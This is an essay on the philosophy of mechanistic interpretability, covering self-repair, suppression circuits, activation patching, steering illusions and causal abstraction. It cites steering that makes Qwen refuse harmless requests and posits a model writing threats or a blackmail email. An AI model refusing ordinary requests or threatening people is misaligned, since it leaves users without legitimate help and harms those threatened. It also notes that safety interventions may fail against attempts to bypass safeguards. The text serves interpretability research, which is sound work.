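Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from damaged networks, but some of the same mechanisms also operate in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 in five of the seven families of open models tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect. For two unrelated random vectors with 4,096 entries, even −0.1 would be extremely unlikely.

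To check that the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size. The larger the contribution, the more the second layer opposed it. When they removed it, the second layer sometimes added something in the same direction, as a backup would, although they warn that this may be a separate effect. They also found that the second layer changes the contribution unevenly, almost completely reversing some directions and strengthening others.

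Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. When the network reaches the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete all but the last. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but the cancellation itself shows that a feature written by a head or neuron in an ordinary run can have little left to contribute one layer later.

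It also limits what a direct effect can tell us about production. If we multiply a layer's contribution by the final matrix, we may be crediting the layer with a push towards some token when that push never reached the end of the network. Salmon's theory requires a conserved quantity to pass from cause to effect, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) asks what that quantity could be in a transformer. The residual stream doesn't conserve a component's contribution in any useful sense if the next layer adds its opposite, even though the contribution stays in the sum.

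### Suppression in language models

GPT-2's circuit for names also contains something close to double prevention. Four heads in the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, attend mostly to the second "John" in the sentence. Their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Because attention weights sum to one, more attention then falls on "Mary". When the researchers patched this path from all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". Patching the heads individually had already reduced the score gap significantly.

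The S-inhibition heads carry information about which name was repeated ("John") and where it first appeared. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, they don't carry the name "Mary", which the name movers copy from its own position. The answer "Mary" depends on the S-inhibition heads because they remove "John" as a competitor. The case isn't as pure as Billy's shot, since a connected computation runs from these heads to the name movers, but it shows how a part can determine which answer the model gives without supplying any of that answer's content.

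If the model avoids the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues made this prediction and tested it by adding a sentence about Mary between the opening, which names both people, and the final clause, where John gives something away. The model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also responded to the second "Mary", which their analysis hadn't covered.

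*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that fits the suppression network more closely. By default, the model responds to a question by saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress this response. In terms of the small network, b is whatever promotes the default, a is the familiarity of the name, n is the "can't answer" response and y is the model answering. If someone asks which sport a famous athlete plays, the familiarity of the name lets the model answer, but something else has to supply the sport.

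Ferrando (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, reports steering experiments on features of this kind. Sparse autoencoders revealed directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, and steering with these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew. This is good evidence that recognition makes a difference to whether the model answers, but not that it helps to produce the content of any answer. If the circuit works as described, a familiar name might switch off the refusal even though the model doesn't know the fact in question, and the model would then give a confident wrong answer.

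### What removing one part at a time misses

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without taking enough account of its known problems. One is overdetermination, where several active causes are each sufficient for the effect. Suppose y is the sum of two neurons' activations, m₁ + m₂, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron leaves y at 1, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. In Mueller's example, one neuron responds to geographical terms, another to political terms, and both feed a part that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts they may look interchangeable, and a researcher would need more varied prompts to see that they have different roles.

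Mueller considers preemption easier to detect because removing the active cause exposes the backup. Mueller also claims that simple ablations would find the active cause, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. In the backup network, y stays at 1 when either m or r is removed alone, so testing each neuron separately would miss both. In real models, repair is usually partial, so most of the important parts still show some effect. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their effects rarely changes which ones researchers pick. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, because researchers normally keep only those whose effect is above a threshold.

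Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination inside a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so each contributes a measurable share of the effect. But some kinds of behaviour may rely on redundancy more than others, and researchers would then systematically overlook those kinds.

Dependence in networks also isn't transitive. In the backup network, r depends on m, because removing m raises r from 0 to 1. y depends on r, because setting r to 1 while m is still 1 raises y to 2. But y doesn't depend on m. If researchers keep only the parts that affect the output, they may leave out the ones that explain how an important part became active.

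Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study found a feature in the model's attention layers that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit showed nothing leading to it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output. This revealed a chain of earlier features that respond first to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing lists. It also revealed features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the particular texts in the sample. Including every local dependence would soon make the circuit too large to understand.

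The most direct way to handle redundancy is to remove parts together. In the backup network, removing both m and r gives y = 0. But larger networks have too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs but about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Even the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found have about 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. They removed each sampled set from both the circuit and the whole model, then compared how well the two still did the task. If the circuit is complete, its performance should drop about as much as the model's.

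Random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave similar results for the circuit and the full model. But a greedy search, which built up a set one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found sets with differences as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score gap. Some of the model's redundancy was therefore missing from the circuit, even though it already included the backup name movers. Mueller recommends greedy search as a compromise because it takes much less compute than trying every set. But if the search ranks parts by the effect of removing each one, it has no basis for choosing the first part in a case like the backup network.

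Researchers can also remove a part and hold the later ones at their original values, as path patching does for chosen routes. This would find m immediately. But it misses influence that passes through the parts held fixed, and the S-inhibition heads matter only through other heads. It also counts contributions that later parts normally cancel. Researchers must also choose what to hold fixed, which was Abrams's objection to treating causation this way. For rescaling, the choice is fairly easy. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the divisor fixed, because changes in it reveal little about what the head does.

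Mueller's other suggestion is to run experiments in both directions, removing a component when it is active and activating it when it isn't. If we set r to 1 in a run where a and b are both 0, y goes from 0 to 1, so r can raise the output. But m would pass the same test, so to find out which of them produced the output in a particular run, we would still have to look at their values there.

### Whether silent parts belong in the explanation

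Someone who thinks that explaining an output means describing how it came about should leave r out, because r contributes nothing in the run where a and b are both 1, just as Billy's presence doesn't help to explain how Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Including r seems natural for someone who cares about difference-making. The output depends on m and r together, though not on either alone, and without r we can't explain why removing m has no effect.

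In practice, interpretability researchers fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues say that a complete circuit contains all the parts that the model uses to perform the task. But their test also counts parts that the model would use if others were missing, so their circuit includes the backup name movers. A simpler circuit without the backups matched the model's normal performance better. Its average score gap was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit did worse only when the researchers removed parts. Mueller and colleagues' survey lists sparsity among the marks of a good explanation, so they would have some reason to prefer the simpler circuit if the aim were only to explain normal behaviour.

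Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), however, point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that calling the excluded components irrelevant is a strong claim that needs testing. They compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations were known. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the variables that the explanation left out. An explanation of the backup network that mentioned only m would fail such a test, since setting r to 1 changes y.

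The backup seems to belong in an explanation of a capacity if it sometimes acts on ordinary inputs. We should mention the backup name movers when explaining why GPT-2 handles names well across all kinds of text, because Rushing and Nanda report that they do move names on some of it, but when explaining why it wrote "Mary" in one sentence, we should mention them only for whatever they contributed to that sentence. A part that acts only after a researcher has removed another part helps explain how the network responds to damage, which is a separate question.

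A suppressed part like n is harder to leave out of an explanation. To explain why the model answered a question about a famous athlete instead of refusing, we have to mention the refusal and what stopped it. To explain why it named that particular sport, we need to mention the parts that supplied the fact, but not the refusal. Someone who holds that causes must produce their effects can accept this by treating the first question as a question about why a process was not interrupted.

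Almost any of a model's features might have changed the answer if it had been active, and an explanation can't list all of them. The meteorite that didn't hit Hall's house raises the same problem. Hitchcock's idea of default values is a reasonable way to choose which ones to include. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" feature is active by default, so we need to explain why it is inactive when the model answers. Thousands of other features are inactive by default, and we don't need to explain why they stayed that way.

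## Whether changing a feature shows that it explains the output

Removing a part of a network sometimes leaves the output unchanged even though that part was producing it, because other parts compensate. Conversely, researchers may change a direction, see the output shift as they expected, and conclude that the network was using that direction, even though it made no difference in ordinary runs. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what counts as an intervention, and the standard account of interventions is James Woodward's.

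### Woodward's four conditions

Manipulability theories of causation hold that a cause is something one can use to change its effect. This fits how scientists run experiments, but some ways of changing a thing give misleading results. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle by hand to match. Storms will still follow low readings, although the needle has no effect on the weather. In another, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because of a placebo effect. She brought about the recovery, but the drug didn't cause it.

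Woodward excludes such cases by specifying what an intervention on a variable X must be like if it is to show whether X causes Y. With I for the intervention, the conditions are:

1. I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on whatever normally sets it.
2. I doesn't cause Y by a route that avoids X.
3. I isn't itself the effect of something that influences Y by a route that avoids X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for any on the path from I through X to Y.

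The barometer experiment breaks the third condition, because the air pressure affects both the needle's position and the weather. The placebo breaks the second condition. If some intervention on X that meets all four conditions would change Y, X causes Y, at least in the circumstances at hand.

The conditions use the word "cause", so no one could learn the concept of causation from them. But none of them refers to a causal link between X and Y, so a researcher can check them without first assuming that X causes Y. The account also treats omissions and double prevention as ordinary causation, since intervening on them would change the outcome. It is therefore a theory of difference-making, and an experiment that meets all its conditions still doesn't show that X produced Y in Hall's sense.

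### Checking patching and steering

By this standard, patching a whole component is close to a perfect intervention, and biologists rarely get as close. In the example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, X is the output of one feed-forward block and Y is the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". The stored numbers replace the block's output entirely, so nothing else determines X. The program leaves the weights, the earlier activations and the other token positions alone, so Y can change only through X. The third condition also holds, as long as the researcher's choice of replacement doesn't depend on anything that affects the output in some other way.

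However, X here is everything the block writes. The two landmarks differ in their city, but also in their country, their age and their shape. If the output changes, at least one of these differences mattered, and the experiment doesn't show which. Some researchers therefore patch along a single direction v of length one. If p is how far the original activation h extends along v, and p′ is how far the replacement does, the result is

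h + (p′ − p)v

Steering violates the first condition as written, since adding a vector leaves the prompt's own contribution to the feature in place. This matters little, because the researcher adds the same amount whatever the prompt is, and the difference between the runs is still due to the addition. Clamping the feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value, avoids the problem.

The second and fourth conditions are harder to meet, because one change to the activations can alter several variables at once. If superposition is right, most pairs of features are not exactly at right angles. If a second feature's direction overlaps with the steering direction by 0.1, adding 10 units along the steering direction also adds 1 unit along the second feature's, and the output may change because of the second feature. Steering can also shrink everything else in the stream. If the added vector is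 half as long as the stream vector and at right angles to it, the stream vector becomes about 12% longer, and the rescaling step then shrinks its original contents by about 11%. Researchers can estimate the effect of this shrinkage by adding a random vector of the same length, but that doesn't show the effect of the overlaps.

Some philosophers think the fourth condition can never hold for a property like a feature. The activations also cause the output, and because a feature supervenes on them, nobody can change it while holding them fixed. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for. This seems right for directions, where it makes sense to hold fixed the rest of the vector but not the numbers that make up the feature.

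The conditions also don't require X to take a value it would ever have in normal operation. Researchers can set any number in a network to any value, including values that no prompt would produce, whereas in many sciences the worry is that an intervention may be impossible, as with changing the moon's gravitational pull. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, therefore add the requirement that an intervention shows that a network uses some information only if the change in behaviour can't be explained merely by the activations being unlike those from training.

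### A patch that misleads

An intervention can meet all four conditions and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (d, k), and the rest of the network uses only the first, so the output is y = d. On ordinary prompts, d is always 0, while k is 1 if the prompt contains some concept and −1 if it doesn't. On these prompts, y is therefore 0 whether or not the concept is present.

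A researcher now patches along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a run with the concept, (0, 1), into a run without it, (0, −1). The first activation extends 1/√2 along v and the second −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1):

(0, −1) + (1, 1) = (1, 0)

The difference in k sets the size of the patch, which changes d as well as k. The output goes from 0 to 1, as if the researcher had switched the concept on, but d is never 1 on an ordinary prompt.

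Other experiments on the same component would expose this. Patching along k alone leaves y at 0, because nothing reads k. Patching along d alone changes nothing, because d is the same in both runs. Replacing the whole activation also leaves y at 0. Running the same patch in the opposite direction would not expose it, because it turns (0, 1) into (−1, 0) and so also seems to work.

Researchers would be quite likely to choose this direction if they let a computer look for one. Patching along the direction (cos θ, sin θ) gives

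y = 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ

which is largest at 45°, the direction in the example. A method called distributed alignment search uses training to find the direction whose patch best produces the expected change in output. For this component, it would pick the most misleading direction available.

Let X be how far the activation extends along (1, 1)/√2 and Z how far it extends along (1, −1)/√2, so that y = (X + Z)/√2. The patch changes X but not Z. It meets Woodward's four conditions for an intervention on X, and y changes, so X is a cause of y on his account. This holds even though Z is always −X in ordinary runs and their effects cancel. The researcher's only mistake is to say that X is the concept. The patch fails the second condition as an intervention on k, which tracks the concept, because it also changes d. The conditions therefore help only if the researcher applies them to the right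 variable.

### The debate about the illusion

This is a small version of the effect that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes in real language models. The paper calls directions like k disconnected, since nothing later in the network uses them, and directions like d dormant, since they could change the output but don't vary between the two prompts. Feed-forward blocks have many of both. A block's neurons affect the rest of the network only through the block's second matrix, which maps many directions in the neurons' activations to zero. Any of those directions that correlates with a concept can act as k.

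Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's circuit for names. They used distributed alignment search on a feed-forward block and found a single direction that seemed to carry information about the names' positions in the sentence, although Wang and colleagues had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. For comparison, they also searched where the earlier circuit analysis had located that information. They found a direction there too, and experiments that went beyond measuring its effect on the output confirmed that it does carry the information.

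Makelov and colleagues accept that the patch can be described, with mathematical equivalence, as separating two directions in the block that carry the information and cancel each other, like X and Z. But their results suggest that a direction like the patched one exists in nearly every feed-forward block between two components that pass a feature along the stream, and they find it implausible that networks contain so many perfectly cancelling pairs for a purpose. They recommend more evidence before concluding that a direction is faithful to the model's computation, and think that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

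Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. Suppose that d and k both track the concept, so the activation is (1, 1) with it and (−1, −1) without it. The natural direction for the concept is again (1, 1)/√2, and half of it is still disconnected. But patching along it turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is what an ordinary prompt with the concept would give. So a disconnected part isn't enough to make a direction misleading. That depends on whether the part that later components read also varies with the concept on ordinary prompts, which researchers can check by recording that part.

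Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions observed in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If so, careful use of the method may avoid most of them. The general difficulty would remain, because the arithmetic of (d, k) doesn't depend on how anyone found the direction. Despite their criticism, Wu and colleagues say that the examples have advanced the field.

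### Finding a fact and editing it

The same question arises when researchers change the weights instead of the activations. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where a language model stores facts, then changed individual facts by editing the weights there. Their edit turns a weight matrix W into W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. When the layer's input has a component along b, the edit adds a multiple of a to the output. If b matches the input for the Eiffel Tower and a shifts the output towards Rome, the model will place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

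An edit to a model's weights may change a fact even if it isn't made where the model stores that fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits can work even on weights that supposedly don't contain the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that editing weights in this way is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction, so an edit can also succeed by activating a dormant path. Other studies from that time found that editing one fact often doesn't change the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. When it doesn't, the edit has changed one answer without changing whatever the model uses to work out related answers.

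Locating a behaviour can still help to change it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used patching to choose which attention heads to steer. For each of three tasks, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the model should answer in prose or in verse. They patched one head at a time from the verse run into the prose run, and measured how much this raised the probability of the whole verse answer relative to the prose one. They then steered the heads with the largest effects, and compared the results with steering heads chosen at random or with probes. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, so it finds correlations, not causes.

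In the model Qwen-14B, steering the heads chosen by patching made the model refuse harmless requests with an average success of 0.46, against 0.20 for heads chosen by probes and 0.25 for random heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that their method consistently beats probes when few heads are steered, but probes did better in some of their averages. When they overwrote heads with an average activation to make Qwen write verse, the heads chosen by probes scored 0.45 and those chosen by patching 0.20. They also ranked heads by the effect of switching each one off. Overwriting the heads chosen this way induced refusal at a rate of only 0.08, worse than random heads. So the heads with the largest effect when switched off aren't necessarily the best ones to steer. The study concerns activations in attention heads, so it doesn't contradict what Hase and colleagues found about facts in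 weights.

### How reliable steering is

The most striking demonstrations come from steering, and most of them use a few well-chosen features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested whether Anthropic's findings with sparse autoencoders hold for a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and feature labels written by another language model. They fixed the random seed and generated 70 tokens for each test.

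The basic results held. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With the feature turned up, it wrote about coffee. Turning the feature down removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts. Steering also worked with some more abstract features, including one for regret and sadness that made the model give cheerful prompts sad endings. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

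Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to stand for the letters "coff". Another, labelled as being about Morocco, responded to "morsel" and "morals". Steering the coffee feature changed the output just as its activations would lead us to expect, but someone who steered it only on prompts about drinks would have confirmed the wrong label.

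The effect sometimes depended oddly on steering strength. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Steering with a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health changed the favourite drink to coffee at strength 5 but to hot tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar began to break down at 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin at every strength tested.

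Labels were also a poor guide to which feature to use. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases to fit each label. The matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five lists. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues also cite a footnote by Templeton and colleagues reporting that the effect of removing a feature correlates much less with how active the feature is than with an estimate of its influence on the output.

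Ronge and colleagues say that their examples aren't representative, so we can't use the study to estimate how often steering fails. A single run at one random seed also can't show whether the switch to soccer was more than chance. But the study shows that failures are easy to find, and that an attractive demonstration is weak evidence that steering will work on another feature or prompt.

### What a successful result supports

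A researcher might make three claims after a successful steering experiment. The control claim is that people can change the output by steering a variable. The use claim is that the network uses that variable in ordinary runs. The explanation claim is that the variable explains a particular output, such as one blackmail email. The experiment directly supports only the control claim, and only for the prompts and steering strengths the researcher tried.

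Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates questions about correlations, interventions and counterfactuals. They apply it to refusal. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, we can conclude that refusal is readable at that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can conclude that intervening there works under the conditions tested, but not that we have found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A counterfactual claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on that occasion.

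In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing the kind of claim with the kind of evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, researchers often used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe the results of a patching experiment. This measure is rough because it depends on how the annotators classified ordinary verbs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

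The use claim needs evidence from ordinary runs. Millière and Buckner list three criteria from philosophical theories of representation. An activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a task-relevant way, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. The misleading direction in the (d, k) example meets the first criterion and seems to meet the second when patched. It fails the second only if the influence must also be present without intervention. Researchers can test for that influence by checking that the variable changes with the concept on ordinary prompts, that later components read the part that changes, and that replacing the component's whole activation has a similar effect. Joshi and colleagues also want evidence that the direction keeps its role on other kinds of text and combines sensibly with other interventions.

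Even a variable that the network regularly uses may not explain a particular output. A model might often threaten people when its "desperate" direction is active, yet write one threat because it was following an instruction in the prompt, with the direction no more active than usual. Testing whether the direction explains that threat requires an experiment on the run that produced it.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about a single prompt as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In one respect, networks are easier to study than this suggests, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random numbers and change a single activation, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The difficulty is deciding which change counts as removing the feature, and what to hold fixed.

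### The case for manipulability

The best defence of manipulability starts with the point that one successful intervention was never meant to be enough for an explanation. Woodward also has a theory of explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on causal explanation. To explain why E has a certain value, we need the actual value of C and a generalisation relating C to E that holds under interventions, and the value of E must follow from them. We must also be able to use the generalisation to work out what E would have been if C had been different. For example, we can use Coulomb's law and the shape of a charged wire to explain the strength of the electric field around it, and to work out what the field would be if we bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation, because changing it wouldn't change the field.

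Generalisations can hold over wider or narrower ranges. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch only until it is stretched too far. Someone who thinks that manipulability is sufficient can therefore say that a feature explains an output if we can use it to predict correctly what would happen under a reasonable range of interventions, and that there is nothing further to ask. If two accounts agree about what would happen under every intervention, insisting that only one describes what "really" drives the output changes no prediction.

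This standard handles the misleading patch well. In the run without the concept, Z is 1/√2, so the researcher's generalisation would be

y = (X + 1/√2)/√2

The generalisation correctly gives 0 for the original run, where X is −1/√2, and 1 for the patched run, where X is 1/√2. But X is also 1/√2 in the ordinary run with the concept, where the output is 0, so the generalisation is wrong about the run that supplied the patch. Adding Z to the explanation makes every answer correct and shows that the two contributions cancel.

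For the coffee feature, the standard similarly supports the description "turning this up favours words that begin with 'coff'", which probably holds for prompts about both drinks and funerals. "Turning this up produces text about coffee" fails for the funeral prompts. The tennis feature does worse, because its output changes from baseball to soccer to tennis as its strength increases, and we can't infer much from that about strengths nobody has tried. Manipulability in this demanding sense is therefore a much better guide than a steering demonstration. But it requires researchers to test ordinary prompts as well as altered ones, and it still misses the parts whose effects a backup hides.

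It also doesn't favour features over prompts. Adding "answer in verse" to a prompt is a nearly perfect intervention. It reliably changes the output and supports many correct answers about what would have happened otherwise. So it explains the verse, but we learn nothing from it about the inside of the model. Someone who cites a feature usually means that it is also a step between the prompt and the output. Manipulating the feature isn't enough to establish this, because a researcher can change the output with a variable that transmits nothing from the prompt, such as the direction (1, 1)/√2.

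Ronge and colleagues think that, for safety, it matters more to know what manipulating a feature does, and how reliably, than to know what the feature represents. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs on trial evidence without a complete account of how the drugs work. Joshi and colleagues consider a related proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025) to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They object that success on one task is evidence about others only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on others.

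The comparison with medicine partly supports the objection. A drug trial is convincing because it includes many patients like those who will take the drug. A steering test includes only prompts that the researchers thought of, and anyone trying to defeat a safety measure will look for different ones. If steering along a direction changes the output through a path that ordinary prompts never use, there is little reason to expect the result to carry over to those prompts.

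## Matching a network to a higher-level account of what it computes

Steering shows what happens when someone changes one variable. Researchers often want to make claims about several variables and how they depend on one another, for example that a network compares two pairs of objects, keeps both results, and then compares them. Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what would make such a claim true. On this theory, a simple model describes a network correctly if interventions on the simple model and matching interventions on the network have matching results. Because this condition is defined only in terms of interventions and their results, the theory is an attempt to make high-level explanation precise using difference-making alone.

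### Two models and a map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the simple account of it as causal models, like the equations for the poisoned coffee. The low-level model, L, has a variable for every number the network computes, and the high-level model, H, has a few variables that people can understand.

An alignment map connects the network to the higher-level account. It assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables and a rule for translating the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. It can leave out some low-level variables.

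*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small, hand-built network that receives four numbers. Part of its task is to tell whether the first two are equal. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both give 0 if the numbers are equal, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive, so both neurons are needed to determine whether the numbers match. The alignment map assigns these two neurons to the high-level variable "the first pair match", and translates their values as "yes" if they are the same and "no" if they differ.

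Let i be an intervention on one or more groups in L, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on H, and let τ translate a whole state of L into a state of H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every allowed i,

τ(L run with i) = H run with ω(i)

There are two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. We can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the final state, or we can translate the intervention, apply it to H, and run H. The condition requires both to give the same result. This includes the case with no intervention, so H must also match the network's ordinary behaviour. Many activation vectors can translate into the same high-level value, which is how the theory accommodates proportionality.

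Geiger and Ibeling's group show that patching, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders can all be described in these terms. This gives researchers a common way to state the claims they make using each method, but it doesn't establish that those claims are true.

### Swapping a value between runs

Nobody can test every intervention on a real network. Researchers usually test interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have on a different input. Suppose we think that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third:

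S = x + y, O = S + z

We choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). On the base, S is 3 and the output O is 6. On the source, S is 9 and O is 15. If we run H on the base but set S to its value from the source, O is 9 + 3 = 12.

We then do the same to the network by running it on the source, storing the activations that the alignment map assigns to S, and substituting them when we run it on the base. If our account is right, the output is 12. An output of 6 would suggest that nothing later in the network uses those activations. An output of 15 would suggest that they carry the whole sum, including z.

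This is activation patching with an exact prediction. In ordinary patching, a researcher may only measure whether and how much the output changes. Here the network has to give the same answer as H.

One correct prediction is still weak evidence. Suppose the network adds y and z first, and the activations we swapped hold T = y + z. T is 11 on the source input, so the output after the swap is 1 + 11 = 12, the same as if the activations held S. A source of (4, 5, 0) would separate the two accounts, because the output would be 9 + 3 = 12 if the activations hold S and 1 + 5 = 6 if they hold T. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, chosen so that rival accounts predict different outputs.

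Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that match the network's output. If the network gives the predicted output for 940 of 1,000 interventions, the score is 94%. When the base and the source are always the same input, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 60% is poor evidence for an account.

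The score has an advantage over steering because every substituted value comes from a real run. But the combination of a source's S with a base's other activations may never occur in an ordinary run. The score is also weaker than the condition it is meant to test, because it measures only whether the outputs match. The network could score well even if other variables inside it don't change as they should under H.

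### Searching for the map

Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a variable like S. A well-studied example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract thinking in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two diamonds and two smiling faces give "yes". So do a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

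An obvious algorithm is to check whether the first pair match (B₁), check whether the second pair match (B₂), and then check whether B₁ and B₂ are the same. An earlier study by Geiger's group trained a network on the task and tested whether it used this algorithm. The researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but they did find a match after rotating the space of activations so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of a set of neurons. A reversible change of variables like this is called a translation. It describes the activations differently without losing any information.

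Distributed alignment search, the method that found the rotation, works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a layer and decide how many dimensions of the translated activations each high-level variable gets.
2. They start with an arbitrary rotation φ, and apply it to the layer's activations in a base run and a source run.
3. They swap the dimensions assigned to B₁, undo φ, and let the network finish the base run.
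4. They check how much probability the network gives to the output that the algorithm predicts, and adjust φ to increase it. The network's own weights don't change.
5. After many such steps, they measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that they didn't use to adjust φ.

The search makes it practical to look for variables that are spread over many neurons. But it also fits the map to the answers that the researchers' hypothesis predicts, and a more flexible map is easier to fit, whatever the network does.

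### Abstraction as a theory of computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that causal abstraction answers the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early answers required only that someone could map the system's states onto the computation's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this requirement is far too weak, because with enough freedom in choosing the map, almost any object would count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must have parts whose causal relations mirror the structure of the computation.

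Their proposal makes Chalmers's requirement exact. Under their "No Computation without Abstraction" principle, a system carries out a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system, possibly after a translation. They also accept Woodward's theory of explanation, which requires that we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm that meets their condition lets us do this in terms that people can understand. So when we say that a child or a network solved the equality task by comparing the two pairs, we give an ordinary causal explanation, with variables taken from the algorithm.

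The proposal also covers what internal states represent. If B₂ is a variable in an algorithm the system carries out, the part of the system that corresponds to B₂ represents whether the second pair match. That part meets the three criteria for representation that Millière and Buckner list, including that it can be wrong, as it would be if someone set it to "no" when the pair matched.

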